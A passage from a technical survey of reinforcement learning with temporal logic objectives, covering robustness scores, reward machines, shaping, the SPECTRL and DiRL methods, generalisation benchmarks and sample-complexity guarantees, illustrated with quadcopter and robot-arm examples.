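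Littman and colleagues' main argument for logic is that one formula can serve in many environments. They compare a reward function to a program that takes an environment as input and outputs a policy. A good program works on every input, but designers often have to change a reward function when the environment changes. In their two-action example, the formula "not in a bad state until at the goal" makes the careful action the better choice at every slip chance below 1, which no uniform penalty does.

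This independence is limited, because someone still has to define "in O" for each new map and each new set of sensors. The claim is also only about which policy is best. A formula that ranks policies correctly may still be hard to learn from, especially if it describes behaviour that never ends. In the example with two actions, a reward machine that fails the run at the first bad state and otherwise gives a reward of 1 at the goal would work as well as the formula. So the gain over a weighted sum comes from judging the run as a whole, and the formula is a compact way to write down that judgment.

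Formulas are also easy to combine. Littman and colleagues express several standard reinforcement learning tasks with short patterns:

| Task | Formula |
|---|---|
| Drive a car to the top of a hill | eventually $p$ |
| Keep a pole from falling | always not $q$ |
| Swing a pendulum upright and hold it there | eventually always $p$ |
| Reach one cell of a grid without entering another | not $q$ until $p$ |

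Joining two formulas with "and" leaves the meaning of each unchanged. If the quadcopter's designer adds "always fuel > 0", a run that enters O still fails. However, adding a term to a weighted sum can change how all the existing terms trade off.

If designers combine rewards instead of formulas, they again have to choose how much weight to give each one. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) let an agent follow several reward machines at once, and the total reward is a weighted sum of the machines' rewards.

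A formula is also useful for testing an agent trained in another way, such as with a hand-written reward. A program can check each recorded flight against the formula and count how many satisfy it, say 93 out of 100. An average return of 7.3 doesn't show how many flights succeeded unless the reader knows the reward's weights and works backwards from them.

### Cost, speed and the severity of failures

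A flight that gets home in 20 steps and one that takes 39 both satisfy the formula, whether they use half the battery or nearly all of it. The objective ranks two policies equally if they are equally likely to succeed, even if one is faster or uses less battery.

A designer can put a time limit in the formula. Signal temporal logic, a related language, has predicates that are inequalities between real numbers, such as "fuel > 0", and operators that can carry time limits, such as "eventually within 30 steps". Such a limit still only separates passing from failing. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) point out in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* that it can also do harm. Their example is a robot that has to put a beer in the fridge. If the designer guesses too low a time limit for opening the door, the robot may find no policy that satisfies the formula, even though it could do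 the job at its own speed.

Treating all failures alike does the most harm when the task is impossible. If a strong headwind keeps the quadcopter from getting home on its battery, every policy satisfies the formula with probability zero. Flying into the building is then as good as any other choice, even though the formula contains "always not O". The designer could add a second formula for this case, such as "always not O" by itself, and have the agent fall back on it. But someone has to foresee the case and decide which formula has priority.

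### Robustness

The yes/no verdict is also a sparse reward, so many researchers replace it with a number called robustness, which measures how far a run is from the border between satisfying and violating the formula. Robustness is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it.

The calculation starts with a margin for each predicate at each step. Li and colleagues write predicates as $f(s) < c$ and use the margin $c - f(s)$. If "in A" means less than 0.2 from the centre of A, a robot at a distance of 0.15 has a margin of 0.05, and a robot at a distance of 0.5 has a margin of $-0.3$. The logical operators then combine the margins:

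| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| not $\varphi$ | minus the robustness of $\varphi$ |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | the smaller of the two |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | the larger of the two |
| always $\varphi$ | the smallest value over the remaining steps |
| eventually $\varphi$ | the largest value over the remaining steps |

Suppose that a robot gets 0.05 inside the border of A, later gets 0.10 inside the border of B, and passes O at a distance of 0.02. At the step when it is deepest in A, "eventually B" has robustness 0.10, the largest margin still to come. "A and eventually B" has the smaller of 0.05 and 0.10, which is 0.05. No other step gives a higher value, so "eventually (A and eventually B)" is also worth 0.05. "Always not O" is worth 0.02, the smallest distance from O during the run. The "and" between the two halves takes the smaller value, so the run's robustness is

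$$\min\bigl(\min(0.05,\, 0.10),\; 0.02\bigr) = 0.02.$$

If the margins are distances, moving the robot by less than 0.02 at each step changes every margin by less than 0.02. Taking minima and maxima can't magnify these changes, so the run still satisfies the formula.

Only the smallest margin affects the robustness in this example, so it would still be 0.02 if the robot flew through the exact centre of A. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the agent works on whichever part of the task has the smallest margin. *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it shadowing and treats it as a defect, because the agent gets no credit for progress on the other parts.

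The quadcopter shows how much progress can go unrewarded. With the margin that Jothimurugan and colleagues use for "reach", which is 1 minus the distance, and with A and B ten units apart, the robustness of "A, then B" for flights that avoid the building is as follows:

| Flight | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Stays at B | −9 |
| Flies halfway to A and hovers | −4 |
| Flies to A and stays there | −4 |
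| Flies to A and halfway back | −4 |
| Flies to A and back to 3 units from B | −2 |

A robot that hovers halfway between A and B is 5 units from each, so both margins are $-4$. If it flies on to A, its margin there rises to 1, but its best margin for B from then on is $-9$. The robustness stays at $-4$ only because "eventually" takes the best step of the run, which is still the halfway point. On the way back, the score doesn't improve until the robot is less than 5 units from B, so an agent that makes small changes to its policy sees no increase in its score for half of the journey.

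The minimum is also awkward for learning algorithms that follow gradients, because its slope jumps when a different margin becomes the smallest. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) replaces it with a smooth approximation. For margins $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the approximation is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\bigl(e^{-\beta x_1} + \dots + e^{-\beta x_k}\bigr),$$

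which can be below the true minimum by up to $(\ln k)/\beta$. For the margins 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02, it gives 0.0195 when $\beta = 100$ but $-0.058$ when $\beta = 10$. At the lower setting, a successful run gets a negative score. *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* found a drawback in every scoring rule it compared. This smooth minimum still suffers from shadowing, and two rules based on averages avoid shadowing but aren't smooth. The paper's own rule is smooth and avoids shadowing, but it gives up the guarantee that a positive score means success.

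### How weights and trade-offs return

Robustness compares margins, so it depends on their units. Suppose a robot hand is 0.3 metres short of its target, and its gripper, which moves on a scale from 0 to 100, is 5 points short of closed. The margins are $-0.3$ and $-5$, so the score depends only on the gripper until the gripper is within 0.3 points of closed. If the designer rescales the gripper to run from 0 to 1, its margin becomes $-0.05$ and the score depends only on the hand. Rescaling can't turn a failed run into a successful one, but it changes which failures score higher. The designer has to choose scales much as they would have chosen weights.

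An agent that maximises average robustness may also accept more failures. Suppose one policy always satisfies the formula with a robustness of 0.02, while a second has a robustness of 0.50 in six runs out of ten and clips the building in the other four, with a robustness of $-0.10$. Their averages are 0.02 and 0.26, so the agent chooses the second policy. For this reason, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) does not maximise expected robustness and uses it only as a secondary measure.

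Robustness can still be the better training signal. In two simulated robot navigation tasks, *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found that an agent trained to maximise robustness did better than one trained to maximise the probability of satisfaction. This is likely because the robustness-trained agent could learn from failed runs.

### An early test against hand-written rewards

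Li and colleagues compared robustness directly with the kind of reward that engineers usually write. They simulated a robot arm with three joints, moving in a plane, with some random noise in its movements. In the harder of two tasks, the tip of the arm had to visit three goals in a fixed order and avoid three obstacles. The formula required each goal in turn, forbade early visits to the later goals, and forbade the arm to go back to a goal. (The last part, "always, if at the goal, then next always not at the goal", is stricter than it sounds, because it requires the arm to leave each goal after a single step.)

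Li and colleagues wrote two rewards by hand for comparison. The discrete one gave 5 for visiting goals in the right order, $-5$ for the wrong order, $-2$ for being in an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The continuous one rewarded the arm for being close to the next goal and far from the other goals and the obstacles. It had three weights, which they chose by searching over a grid of values.

Li and colleagues trained agents on all three rewards with the same learning algorithm. Each run lasted 500 steps, and training took 500 iterations and was repeated with four random seeds. They also tried the hand-written rewards with a second algorithm that could use the reward at each step, but this made little difference. The agent trained with the formula learned fastest and finished with the best score by a considerable margin. The discrete reward was too sparse for the agent to learn anything useful.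 In the easier task, which had one goal and two obstacles, the well-tuned continuous reward did about as well as the formula.

The second experiment used a real Baxter robot, which had to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula required the robot never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot, and to keep its gripper closed until then and open afterwards. Training took 80 iterations of ten attempts, each about six seconds long. Li and colleagues removed the toaster during training and let the gripper enter the space the toaster would have filled, penalizing it more the deeper it went. In the simulations, this had helped learning more than ending the run at the first contact. The resulting policy succeeded in all 10 trials. A policy trained on a hand-tuned reward failed because it never learned when to open the gripper.

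This is good evidence that robustness works as a reward for training a robot on a task with several stages, but weaker evidence that formulas are better than hand-written rewards. In the simulated tasks, Li and colleagues measured all three agents by robustness, though only one had been trained to maximise it. They chose robustness because returns under different rewards aren't comparable and a positive robustness guarantees success. But counting the runs that satisfied the formula would have been fairer to the other two agents.

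The formula also needed tuning. For the toast task, Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper's margins by hand to match the others, and they warn that otherwise the agent may focus only on one part of the task. The hand-written reward had three weights to tune, and a thorough search was impractical on a physical robot, so a better choice of weights might have worked. Ten successes are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A policy that succeeds 75 per cent of the time would succeed in all ten trials about once in every 18 sets of ten.

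Memory also complicates the comparison. The hand-written rewards for the three goals needed an extra record of which goals the arm had already visited. Robustness needed no such record because the program calculated it from the complete run. The arm's policy had separate settings for every time step, so it could learn to head for the first goal early in the run and the third goal late. The time step can therefore substitute for a record of visited goals if every run unfolds in much the same way.

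### Later comparisons

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested robustness as a reward without the clock, using a neural network policy whose only input was the robot's current state. On "A, then B, never O", it performed about as well as SPECTRL in at least some executions, even though the score doesn't change for a long stretch of the flight. The robot can do this task without memory if it flies up one side of the building and down the other, because it then never needs two different actions in the same place.

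With a third goal at (10, 0), the robot has to fly up from (5, 0) at the start and turn right there later. The network without memory did poorly on the tasks with three, four and five goals, while SPECTRL, which gives the policy a record of its progress, did well. Robustness accounted for the order of the goals, but a policy that couldn't tell which goal came next couldn't use that information.

Even with memory, the robustness of a long formula may remain unknown until the run ends, as Gómez Ruiz and colleagues note. A quadcopter whose closest approach to O so far is 0.3 units can't finish with a robustness above 0.3 for "always not O", but it could still finish with much less. They therefore calculate a lower and an upper bound on robustness at each step. They detect events during the run with formulas that cover only a few steps, and keep formulas about the whole run for evaluating the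 agent afterwards.

Bozkurt and colleagues gave the robustness reward a stronger test by letting the policy see the past. In five simulated environments, including a cart with a pole and several robot arms, a point had to move far enough to the right, then far enough to the left, without leaving a safe range. In a harder version, it also had to return to the middle within 30 steps of reaching either side. Some agents received the robustness at each step as a reward and could see the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, with 500 covering the whole history because runs lasted at most 500 steps. Another agent had a recurrent neural network. Bozkurt and colleagues' own agents received rewards and a memory state from an automaton that a program had built from the formula.

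On the easier version, the agents with the automaton quickly learned to satisfy the formula in every run. They had higher success rates than the others in four of the five environments, and in the fifth the others were competitive. On the harder version, the time limit made the agents with the robustness reward perform much worse, while those with the automaton stayed at or near the best possible success rate. The agents with the automaton also achieved higher robustness, although the others were trained directly on robustness.

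The agents that saw all 500 had the information about past positions, so missing information can't explain their results. But the two groups differed in both their rewards and the form of their memory, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A comparison between two versions of the automaton is easier to interpret. One changed its memory state only when a predicate became true or false, and the other also used the size of the margin. Both satisfied the formula about equally often, but the second usually did so by a larger margin.

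## Turning a formula into rewards and subtasks

A formula is true or false of a finished run, but a learning agent has to choose an action at every step. To guide those choices, a program can translate the formula into an automaton, join the automaton to the environment, and derive rewards from it, so the designer doesn't have to write a reward machine by hand. The first two steps are mechanical for tasks that end, such as the quadcopter's. The third is harder, because the agent may never learn from a reward even if it defines the task correctly.

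### From formula to automaton

The version of the running task that ends at B is "not O until (A and (not O until B))". A method called progression rewrites the formula after every step into what the rest of the run must still satisfy. It relies on the fact that "$\varphi$ until $\psi$" is true now if $\psi$ is true now, or if $\varphi$ is true now and "$\varphi$ until $\psi$" is true from the next step on. The program fills in the predicates it can already check and simplifies what is left.

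While the robot is in open air, the whole formula carries over to the next step. When the robot enters A, only "not O until B" remains. (Strictly, the robot could also wait for a later visit to A, but every run that succeeds this way also satisfies "not O until B", so the program drops this alternative.) If the robot then enters B, the remaining formula is "true". If it enters O at any point before reaching B, the remaining formula is "false".

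However long the run, only four different formulas can appear, and each becomes a memory state of the automaton:

| Memory state | Formula still to satisfy | In A | In B | In O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking A | not O until (A and (not O until B)) | seeking B | seeking A | failed |
| Seeking B | not O until B | seeking B | done | failed |
| Done | true | done | done | done |
| Failed | false | failed | failed | failed |

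This is the same automaton as the hand-written reward machine. A small change to the formula can produce a different automaton. If the formula is "eventually (A and eventually B), and always not O", then "always not O" remains after the flight home. That is neither true nor false until the run stops, so the program would have to withhold the reward until then.

The automaton can also be much larger than the formula. To check that a robot has visited ten places in any order, the automaton needs a separate state for each possible set of places visited so far, for a total of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states.

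Next, the program pairs the memory states with the environment's states, as for a hand-written reward machine. On a grid of 100 cells, this gives the quadcopter 200 augmented states in which the task is unfinished. The agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching "done" and 0 otherwise.

This reward is sparse, and the agent may never find it by chance. Suppose an untrained quadcopter picks each velocity at random between $-1$ and 1. Over 40 steps, its random moves largely cancel out, and in about two runs out of three it ends within 3.7 units of its starting height. The task requires it to climb at least 9 units and come down at least 8 without hitting the building.

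### Paying for progress without changing the task

Because the automaton records the visit to A, the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues can pay for it without changing which policy is best. Let the potential be 0.5 while the robot is seeking B and 0 in every other memory state, with no discounting. The extra reward for each move is the new potential minus the old one. If the potential returns to zero when time runs out, the payments are as follows:

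| Run | On entering A | At the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches A, then B | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Reaches A, then enters O | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Reaches A, then runs out of steps | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Never reaches A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are the same as without shaping, but the agent now gets half of the reward as soon as it reaches A. It loses that half if it doesn't get home.

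In the earlier example with a long and a short route, separate rewards for A and B made the robot choose the less reliable route. With potential-based shaping, the two routes have expected returns of 0.5 and 0.7, so the robot chooses the more reliable one. This also works in random environments, because shaping doesn't change the total reward for any run and so doesn't change the averages.

The method doesn't guarantee faster learning. For example, a potential based on closeness to A would not change the best policy, but it would at first draw the robot towards the building.

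### SPECTRL's task monitor

Jothimurugan and colleagues use a different form of shaping in the compiler for SPECTRL, their specification language built from "achieve", "ensuring", "or" and sequences. The compiler turns a specification into a task monitor, an automaton that can also store numbers in registers. For the quadcopter's task with a fuel limit, the monitor has four registers. Two store how far inside A and B the robot was when it completed each visit. The other two store the shortest distance to O and the lowest fuel level so far. A run that reaches the final monitor state receives the smallest of the four numbers as its reward, a form of robustness.

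The registers create a problem that a plain automaton doesn't have. Suppose the robot enters A at step 10, when it is 0.9 units from the centre, and is only 0.2 units from the centre at step 11. The "reach" margin is 1 minus the distance, so it is 0.1 at step 10 and 0.8 at step 11. If the monitor moved on at step 10, the register would stay at 0.1 and the run's final reward could not exceed 0.1. A program that calculates robustness after the run can pick the best moment, but the robot has to decide during the run, when it doesn't yet know whether a better moment is coming.

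SPECTRL therefore lets the policy choose, at each step, both a velocity and whether the monitor should move on, provided that the conditions for moving on hold. Waiting may improve the margin at A, but it uses steps and fuel that the robot needs for the flight home. The policy has a separate small neural network for each monitor state, so one network flies the robot to A and another flies it back.

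A run that stops before the final monitor state would still get a reward of minus infinity, however close it came. SPECTRL replaces this with two kinds of partial credit, one for completing more subtasks and one for getting closer to completing the current one. If the run ends in monitor state $q$, its score is

$$\max_j \alpha(s_j) + 2C_u\,(d_q - D) + C_\ell.$$

- $\alpha(s_j)$ is the margin for the next subtask at step $j$, and the maximum covers the steps since the monitor entered $q$.
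- $d_q$ is the length of the longest path from the start of the monitor to $q$, and $D$ is the largest such length for any monitor state.
- $C_u$ is a number at least as large as any margin, positive or negative.
- $C_\ell$ is a number below the reward of every run that reaches the final state.

The middle term makes each completed subtask worth more than any improvement within a subtask. To see the effect, take a monitor with just the states "seeking A", "seeking B" and "done", so that $D = 2$, and let $C_u = 20$ and $C_\ell = -1$. (The monitor in the paper has one more state, which checks the constraints.) The table scores the same incomplete flights that exposed the weakness of robustness earlier:

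| Flight | Robustness | SPECTRL score |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at B | −9 | −90 |
| Flies halfway to A and hovers | −4 | −85 |
| Flies to A and stays there | −4 | −50 |
| Flies to A and halfway back | −4 | −45 |
| Flies to A and back to 3 units from B | −2 | −43 |

Robustness gave three of these flights the same score, whereas SPECTRL's score rises at every stage.

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a run with a higher reward than another before they add this partial credit also has a higher score afterwards. In a deterministic environment, a fixed policy always produces the same run, so the best policy remains the best. The proof doesn't extend to random environments, where the agent compares averages over many runs. Suppose one policy succeeds in 70 per cent of runs and stays at B in the rest, while another succeeds in 60 per cent and otherwise stops 3 units short of B. If a successful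 run scores 0.5, the averages are $-26.7$ and $-16.9$, so the agent prefers the policy that succeeds less often, whereas potential-based shaping would have ranked them correctly.

SPECTRL learned well even though the simulated robot's movements included random disturbances. Jothimurugan and colleagues report a success rate of at least 97 per cent on every task in their benchmark. The seven main tasks ranged from reaching A to visiting five goals in a row, and one offered a choice between two first goals. The 97 per cent figure is somewhat generous, because some runs fell short on the two longest tasks. The published learning curves also leave out the best and worst of every five runs.

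The comparisons included Li and colleagues' robustness reward and the constrained cross-entropy method, which handles a goal and its safety constraints separately. The constrained method did worse once the constraints covered the robot's fuel as well as the building. On the task with a choice, the robustness reward matched SPECTRL in some executions but took longer to learn. In another test, a cart had to move right and then back while keeping a pole within 12 degrees of upright. SPECTRL learned this fastest, the robustness reward learned it more slowly, and the constrained method failed to learn it.

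### A first goal that leads nowhere

Partial credit for subtasks assumes that completing one brings the agent closer to completing the next. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows how this assumption can fail, using a robot in a three-by-three grid of rooms. The robot starts in the bottom-left room. It must visit either the top-left room (A1) or the bottom-right room (A2), then go to the top-right room (B), while avoiding an obstacle in the middle-left room. The obstacle makes A1 harder to reach than A2, but walls block the direct way from A2 to B.

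The specification allows either A1 or A2 as the first goal, so SPECTRL gives the same credit for completing either. An agent that improves its policy in small steps is likely to learn the easy route to A2 first. From there, it can raise its score a little by moving towards B until it reaches the wall. To score higher, it would have to learn the harder route to A1 instead, which would probably lower its score at first because it would lose the credit for A2.

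The rewards specify the task correctly here, since the policy with the highest score still goes through A1, but the learning algorithm may never find that policy. Potential-based shaping can fail in the same way.

SPECTRL, the robustness reward and two methods based on reward machines all failed to learn this task in the experiments. The learning curves don't show which first goal the failed agents chose. But the same methods also failed when the researchers removed the obstacle, which made the two first goals about equally hard to reach, and they did reasonably well on tasks that ended at the first goal. Both results suggest that the blocked way out of A2 was the main problem.

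### Planning over subtasks

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues' own method, DiRL, divides the work between a planner and a learner. It first turns the specification into a graph. Each vertex is a region the robot may have to reach, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to the next without breaking the safety rule. For the nine rooms, the graph has four edges: from the start to A1, from the start to A2, from A1 to B and from A2 to B. The graph comes from the formula alone, so it doesn't show that the way from A2 to B is blocked.

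DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge and estimates how often it succeeds by running it many times. If the policy for an edge succeeds with probability $P$, the edge has a cost of $-\log P$. The success probabilities along a path multiply, so their costs add up, and the path with the lowest total cost is the one most likely to succeed. This makes it possible to use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. Here are some invented success rates for the nine rooms:

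| Edge | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start to A1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Start to A2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A1 to B | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| A2 to B | 0.10 | 2.30 |

DiRL begins by training policies for the two edges that leave the start. A2 has the lower cost, so the algorithm next trains a policy for the edge from A2 to B. That policy rarely succeeds, so the cost of reaching B through A2 is $0.05 + 2.30 = 2.35$. A1, at a cost of 0.22, is now the nearest unexamined region, so the algorithm trains a policy from A1 to B and finds a path with a total cost of 0.33. B is now the nearest region left, so the search ends. The robot will go through A1 and succeed with a probability of $0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.72$, compared with 0.095 through A2.

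DiRL trains a policy for an edge only when the search needs that edge's cost. If the way from A2 to B had been clear, with a success rate of 0.90, the path through A2 would have cost only 0.16. The search would then have ended before it looked beyond A1, and DiRL would have needed one less round of training.

Training in this order also helps DiRL choose starting points. A policy for the edge from A1 to B starts somewhere in A1, and a policy that works from the centre of the room may fail from the doorway. By the time DiRL trains the policy for this edge, it already has one that reaches A1, so it uses the places where that policy arrives as starting points.

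Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen path's success rate is a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the specification. The true probability can be higher because the robot may complete the task in an unplanned way. They don't prove that the path is the best one. Dijkstra's algorithm assumes fixed edge weights, but here an edge's weight depends on where the robot enters the region. DiRL also fixes one sequence of regions in advance, although the best next goal may differ from one side of a room to the other. And each policy is trained only to complete its own edge, so it can leave the robot badly placed for the next one, as in the hierarchical methods described earlier.

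DiRL still depends partly on weights. To train the policy for an edge, it sums a reward for being close to the next region and a penalty for breaking the safety rule, and the balance between the two depends on the units of measurement. But DiRL chooses between paths by their measured success rates, so if a poor balance leaves one edge with a low success rate, the search can choose a path that avoids that edge.

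### How DiRL compared with other methods

DiRL learned the nine-rooms task. R-AVI, which also plans over subtasks, was the only other method that could handle a blocked path from A2 to B, and it succeeded only on the version without the obstacle.

A larger test used 16 rooms and tasks made up of segments, in each of which the robot had to reach the diagonally opposite corner of a rectangle of rooms by way of either of the other two corners. The longest task had four segments, or eight goals in a row. None of the other methods got beyond one segment, while DiRL learned all the tasks, including in a version of the building with many doors blocked. The number of training steps it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges, which grows much more slowly than the number of routes. Each segment adds four edges but doubles the number of routes, so ten segments would have 40 edges and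 1,024 routes.

In the third test, a simulated robot arm had to approach a block, grip it, lift it and carry it to a target. DiRL also learned this task and a version with a choice between two pairs of targets, but the other methods did not.

The comparison favours DiRL in one respect, because DiRL assumes that training can restart from any state the robot has already been in, which is easy in a simulator but not with a real quadcopter. The step counts include only the steps used to train the edge policies. Without restarts, the robot would have to fly to A each time before practising the flight home. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues suggest using the policies already learned to make that flight, though training would then take more steps.

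### Following formulas not seen in training

SPECTRL and DiRL learn one task at a time. If the quadcopter's owner changes the order of the goals, training has to restart or at least resume. Newer methods, such as Jackermeier and Abate's *DeepLTL* (2024), train a single agent on many random formulas so that it can follow a new one immediately. In DeepLTL, a program works out which sequences of subgoals would satisfy the new formula, and the agent's policy takes an encoding of such a sequence and the robot's observations as input. Jackermeier and Abate tested it on sequences of goals, on sequences with regions to avoid, and on more complicated formulas, including some for tasks that never end.

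Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, compared DeepLTL with four other methods of this kind. The methods differ mainly in how much of the formula the policy sees:

- LTL2Action uses progression to keep track of the remaining formula and gives the policy an encoding of all of it.
- RAD-embeddings gives the policy an encoding of the automaton.
- GCRL-LTL searches the automaton for a promising sequence of subgoals.
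- GenZ-LTL shows the policy only the current subgoal, and treats the regions to avoid as a hard constraint.

The benchmark has three main settings: a grid of letters, a floor with coloured zones and a robot arm among coloured regions. The positions of the letters and zones change from run to run. One of the simpler formulas is "not green until (blue or magenta, and then not green until yellow)", which has the same structure as the nine-rooms task. Guo and colleagues first tested each method on formulas like those in its training, and then on longer or differently structured ones. The table gives the percentage of runs that satisfied the formula, averaged over five training runs:

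| Method | Letters: familiar | Letters: new | Zones: familiar | Zones: new | Arm: familiar | Arm: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59 | 1 | 58 | 4 | 37 | 0 |
| GCRL-LTL | 76 | 66 | 85 | 63 | 90 | 82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 91 | 79 | 92 | 69 | 96 | 75 |
| DeepLTL | 83 | 70 | 84 | 71 | 98 | 95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 98 | 94 | 98 | 96 | 100 | 100 |

LTL2Action almost never satisfied a new kind of formula. DeepLTL lost 13 percentage points in two of the settings and 3 in the other. GenZ-LTL lost very little, probably because a new formula, however long, consists of familiar subgoals, and its policy receives only one at a time. GenZ-LTL comes from the same research group as the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful.

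A policy that receives only its current subgoal can't plan ahead. In the nine rooms, it would have no basis for choosing A1 over A2 unless something else made that choice for it. The benchmark scatters its regions in open space, where such dead ends are unlikely, so the results don't show how GenZ-LTL would handle them.

Safety violations were common in tasks with no end. In one such task in the coloured zones, the agent had to keep visiting blue and green forever and never enter yellow or magenta. DeepLTL entered a forbidden zone in 34 per cent of runs, GCRL-LTL in 46 per cent and GenZ-LTL in 4 per cent. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods handle safety. DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL use a threshold to decide which actions are too risky, and the right threshold varies from one formula to another.

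All of these tests used new formulas built from familiar predicates. An agent that has learned what "blue" and "green" mean can follow new instructions about blue and green, but not about a colour or an object it has never encountered. Guo and colleagues list this limitation as an open problem.

### Keeping track of deadlines

Time limits need a different kind of automaton. Suppose the robot must return to a region within one unit of time whenever it leaves. Each departure starts a new deadline, and an earlier one may still be running. Bozkurt and colleagues built reward machines from signal temporal logic for the tests described earlier. To handle overlapping deadlines, these machines keep a list of copies of the automaton, each with its own clock.

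In the worked example, the region runs from position 3 to position 5, and the robot is at 3.1, just inside the edge. The program treats readings this close to the edge as uncertain, so it gives the robot a 0.6 chance of being inside and a 0.4 chance of having left. If the robot has left, it must meet a new deadline and still obey the rule in future, so the program divides the 0.4 equally between a new copy, whose clock starts at zero, and the original one. The original copy now has a weight of $0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8$ and the new one has 0.2. Only the original copy is in an accepting state, so the agent gets a reward of 0.08 out of a possible 0.1 for that step.

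As in SPECTRL, the policy makes some of the automaton's choices. Here it decides when to declare that the robot has reached the region and that the rule about returning now applies.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with certainty. A lower return doesn't show how often a policy satisfies the formula, because a robot that violates it by missing a deadline loses only the share of the reward that belongs to the late clock. A policy with a return of 0.9 may satisfy the formula in most runs or in none. The list of copies could grow without limit, so the program caps the list's length and counts any copy that doesn't fit as a failure.

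### Learning without an automaton

All of these methods except the simplest uses of robustness need a program that can break the formula into memory states or subgoals. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, try to avoid this step. They point out that an automaton can be far too large to build in the worst case, and that no finite automaton can represent a task with unlimited counting.

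The method uses two neural networks, a predictor and an actor. The predictor takes the run so far as input and estimates the probability that the run will satisfy the specification. The actor chooses actions based on the current state and the predictor's internal features, which are the numbers the predictor uses to calculate its estimate. A program still has to check whether each finished run satisfied the specification, and the predictor learns from the results.

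The idea is that a good prediction requires the information an automaton would store. When the quadcopter is beside the building at (6.5, 5), its chance of success depends on whether it has already been to A. If the chance is 0.2 before the visit and 0.6 after, the predictor has to distinguish the two situations, and the actor can then use the difference to choose whether to fly up or down.

Brozovich and colleagues prove that the features are enough for an optimal policy, but only by assuming that different memory states always lead to clearly different chances of success. This assumption can fail in two ways. At the start of training, the quadcopter almost never succeeds, so its chance is close to zero whether or not it has been to A. And in some tasks, two memory states have equal chances of success but require different actions. Suppose a robot has to visit two places in any order, has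 visited one, and is now halfway between them. Its chance of success is the same whichever place it visited, but it needs to go in opposite directions in the two cases. The predictor's features might still record the difference, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

In the first experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to keep visiting two landmarks, go to a third whenever it had touched a fourth, stay away from a fifth, and avoid a second robot. It earned a reward of 1 each time it completed the whole specification. Actor-Predictor reached an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 for CyclER and 0.057 for LCER, which both had access to the automaton. CyclER's and LCER's results varied a good deal across the five training runs, so Actor-Predictor's lead over CyclER is uncertain. Actor-Predictor was also the slowest to learn, which Brozovich and colleagues attribute to its sparse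 rewards and the lack of an automaton.

They also found that a linear classifier could identify the correct memory state from the predictor's internal state 99.6 per cent of the time, even though the predictor had never been given the automaton.

In the second experiment, a counting task on a grid, the agent had to complete one errand $n$ times and then a second errand exactly $n$ times, for a reward of $n$. Four of the five Actor-Predictor agents reached $n = 9$, and the fifth stopped at 1. CyclER reached 2. Its automaton needed 137 memory states to count to 15, and could count no higher. Two standard learning algorithms, whose networks had the same type of memory as the predictor, reached about 1.

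It isn't clear how much of this success is due to the predictor. Actor-Predictor also gives exponentially more weight to runs with high rewards, so a rare run with $n = 3$ counts for far more than many runs with $n = 2$. When Brozovich and colleagues reduced this weighting to its lowest setting, Actor-Predictor also got no further than $n = 1$. They did not test the standard algorithms with the stronger weighting. The weighting doesn't change which policy is best when the reward is always 0 or 1, but when the reward can grow, it favours policies that take risks for an occasional high score.

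## When a logical objective can be learned with guarantees

Q-learning with a reward machine eventually converges to an optimal policy, but the proof doesn't give a number of training steps after which a designer could stop and trust the result. Algorithms for discounted rewards can have such a guarantee, but for most temporal logic formulas, no algorithm can. The usual workarounds change the task or assume something about the environment.

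### A number of samples fixed in advance

The standard guarantee is called probably approximately correct, or PAC. The designer chooses a tolerance and an acceptable chance of failure, say 0.05 for each. A PAC algorithm then trains for some number of steps $N$ and, with probability at least 0.95, returns a policy whose value is within 0.05 of the best possible. $N$ can depend on the tolerance, the chance of failure, the formula or reward, and the number of states and actions, but not on the environment's transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them. Bansal notes that efficient PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards.

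Discounting makes this possible because late rewards add little to the return. If no reward is larger than 1, everything after step $H$ adds at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that is less than 0.01 after 917 steps, so the agent can treat an endless problem as if it ended after 917 steps. An event with a chance of one in a million per step will probably not happen in that time, and overlooking it does little harm.

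### Staying in a good state forever

Littman and colleagues use a small example to show a problem with logical specifications. An agent starts in a good state $g$ and has two actions. Each action keeps it in $g$ with some probability and otherwise moves it out. The task is "always $g$".

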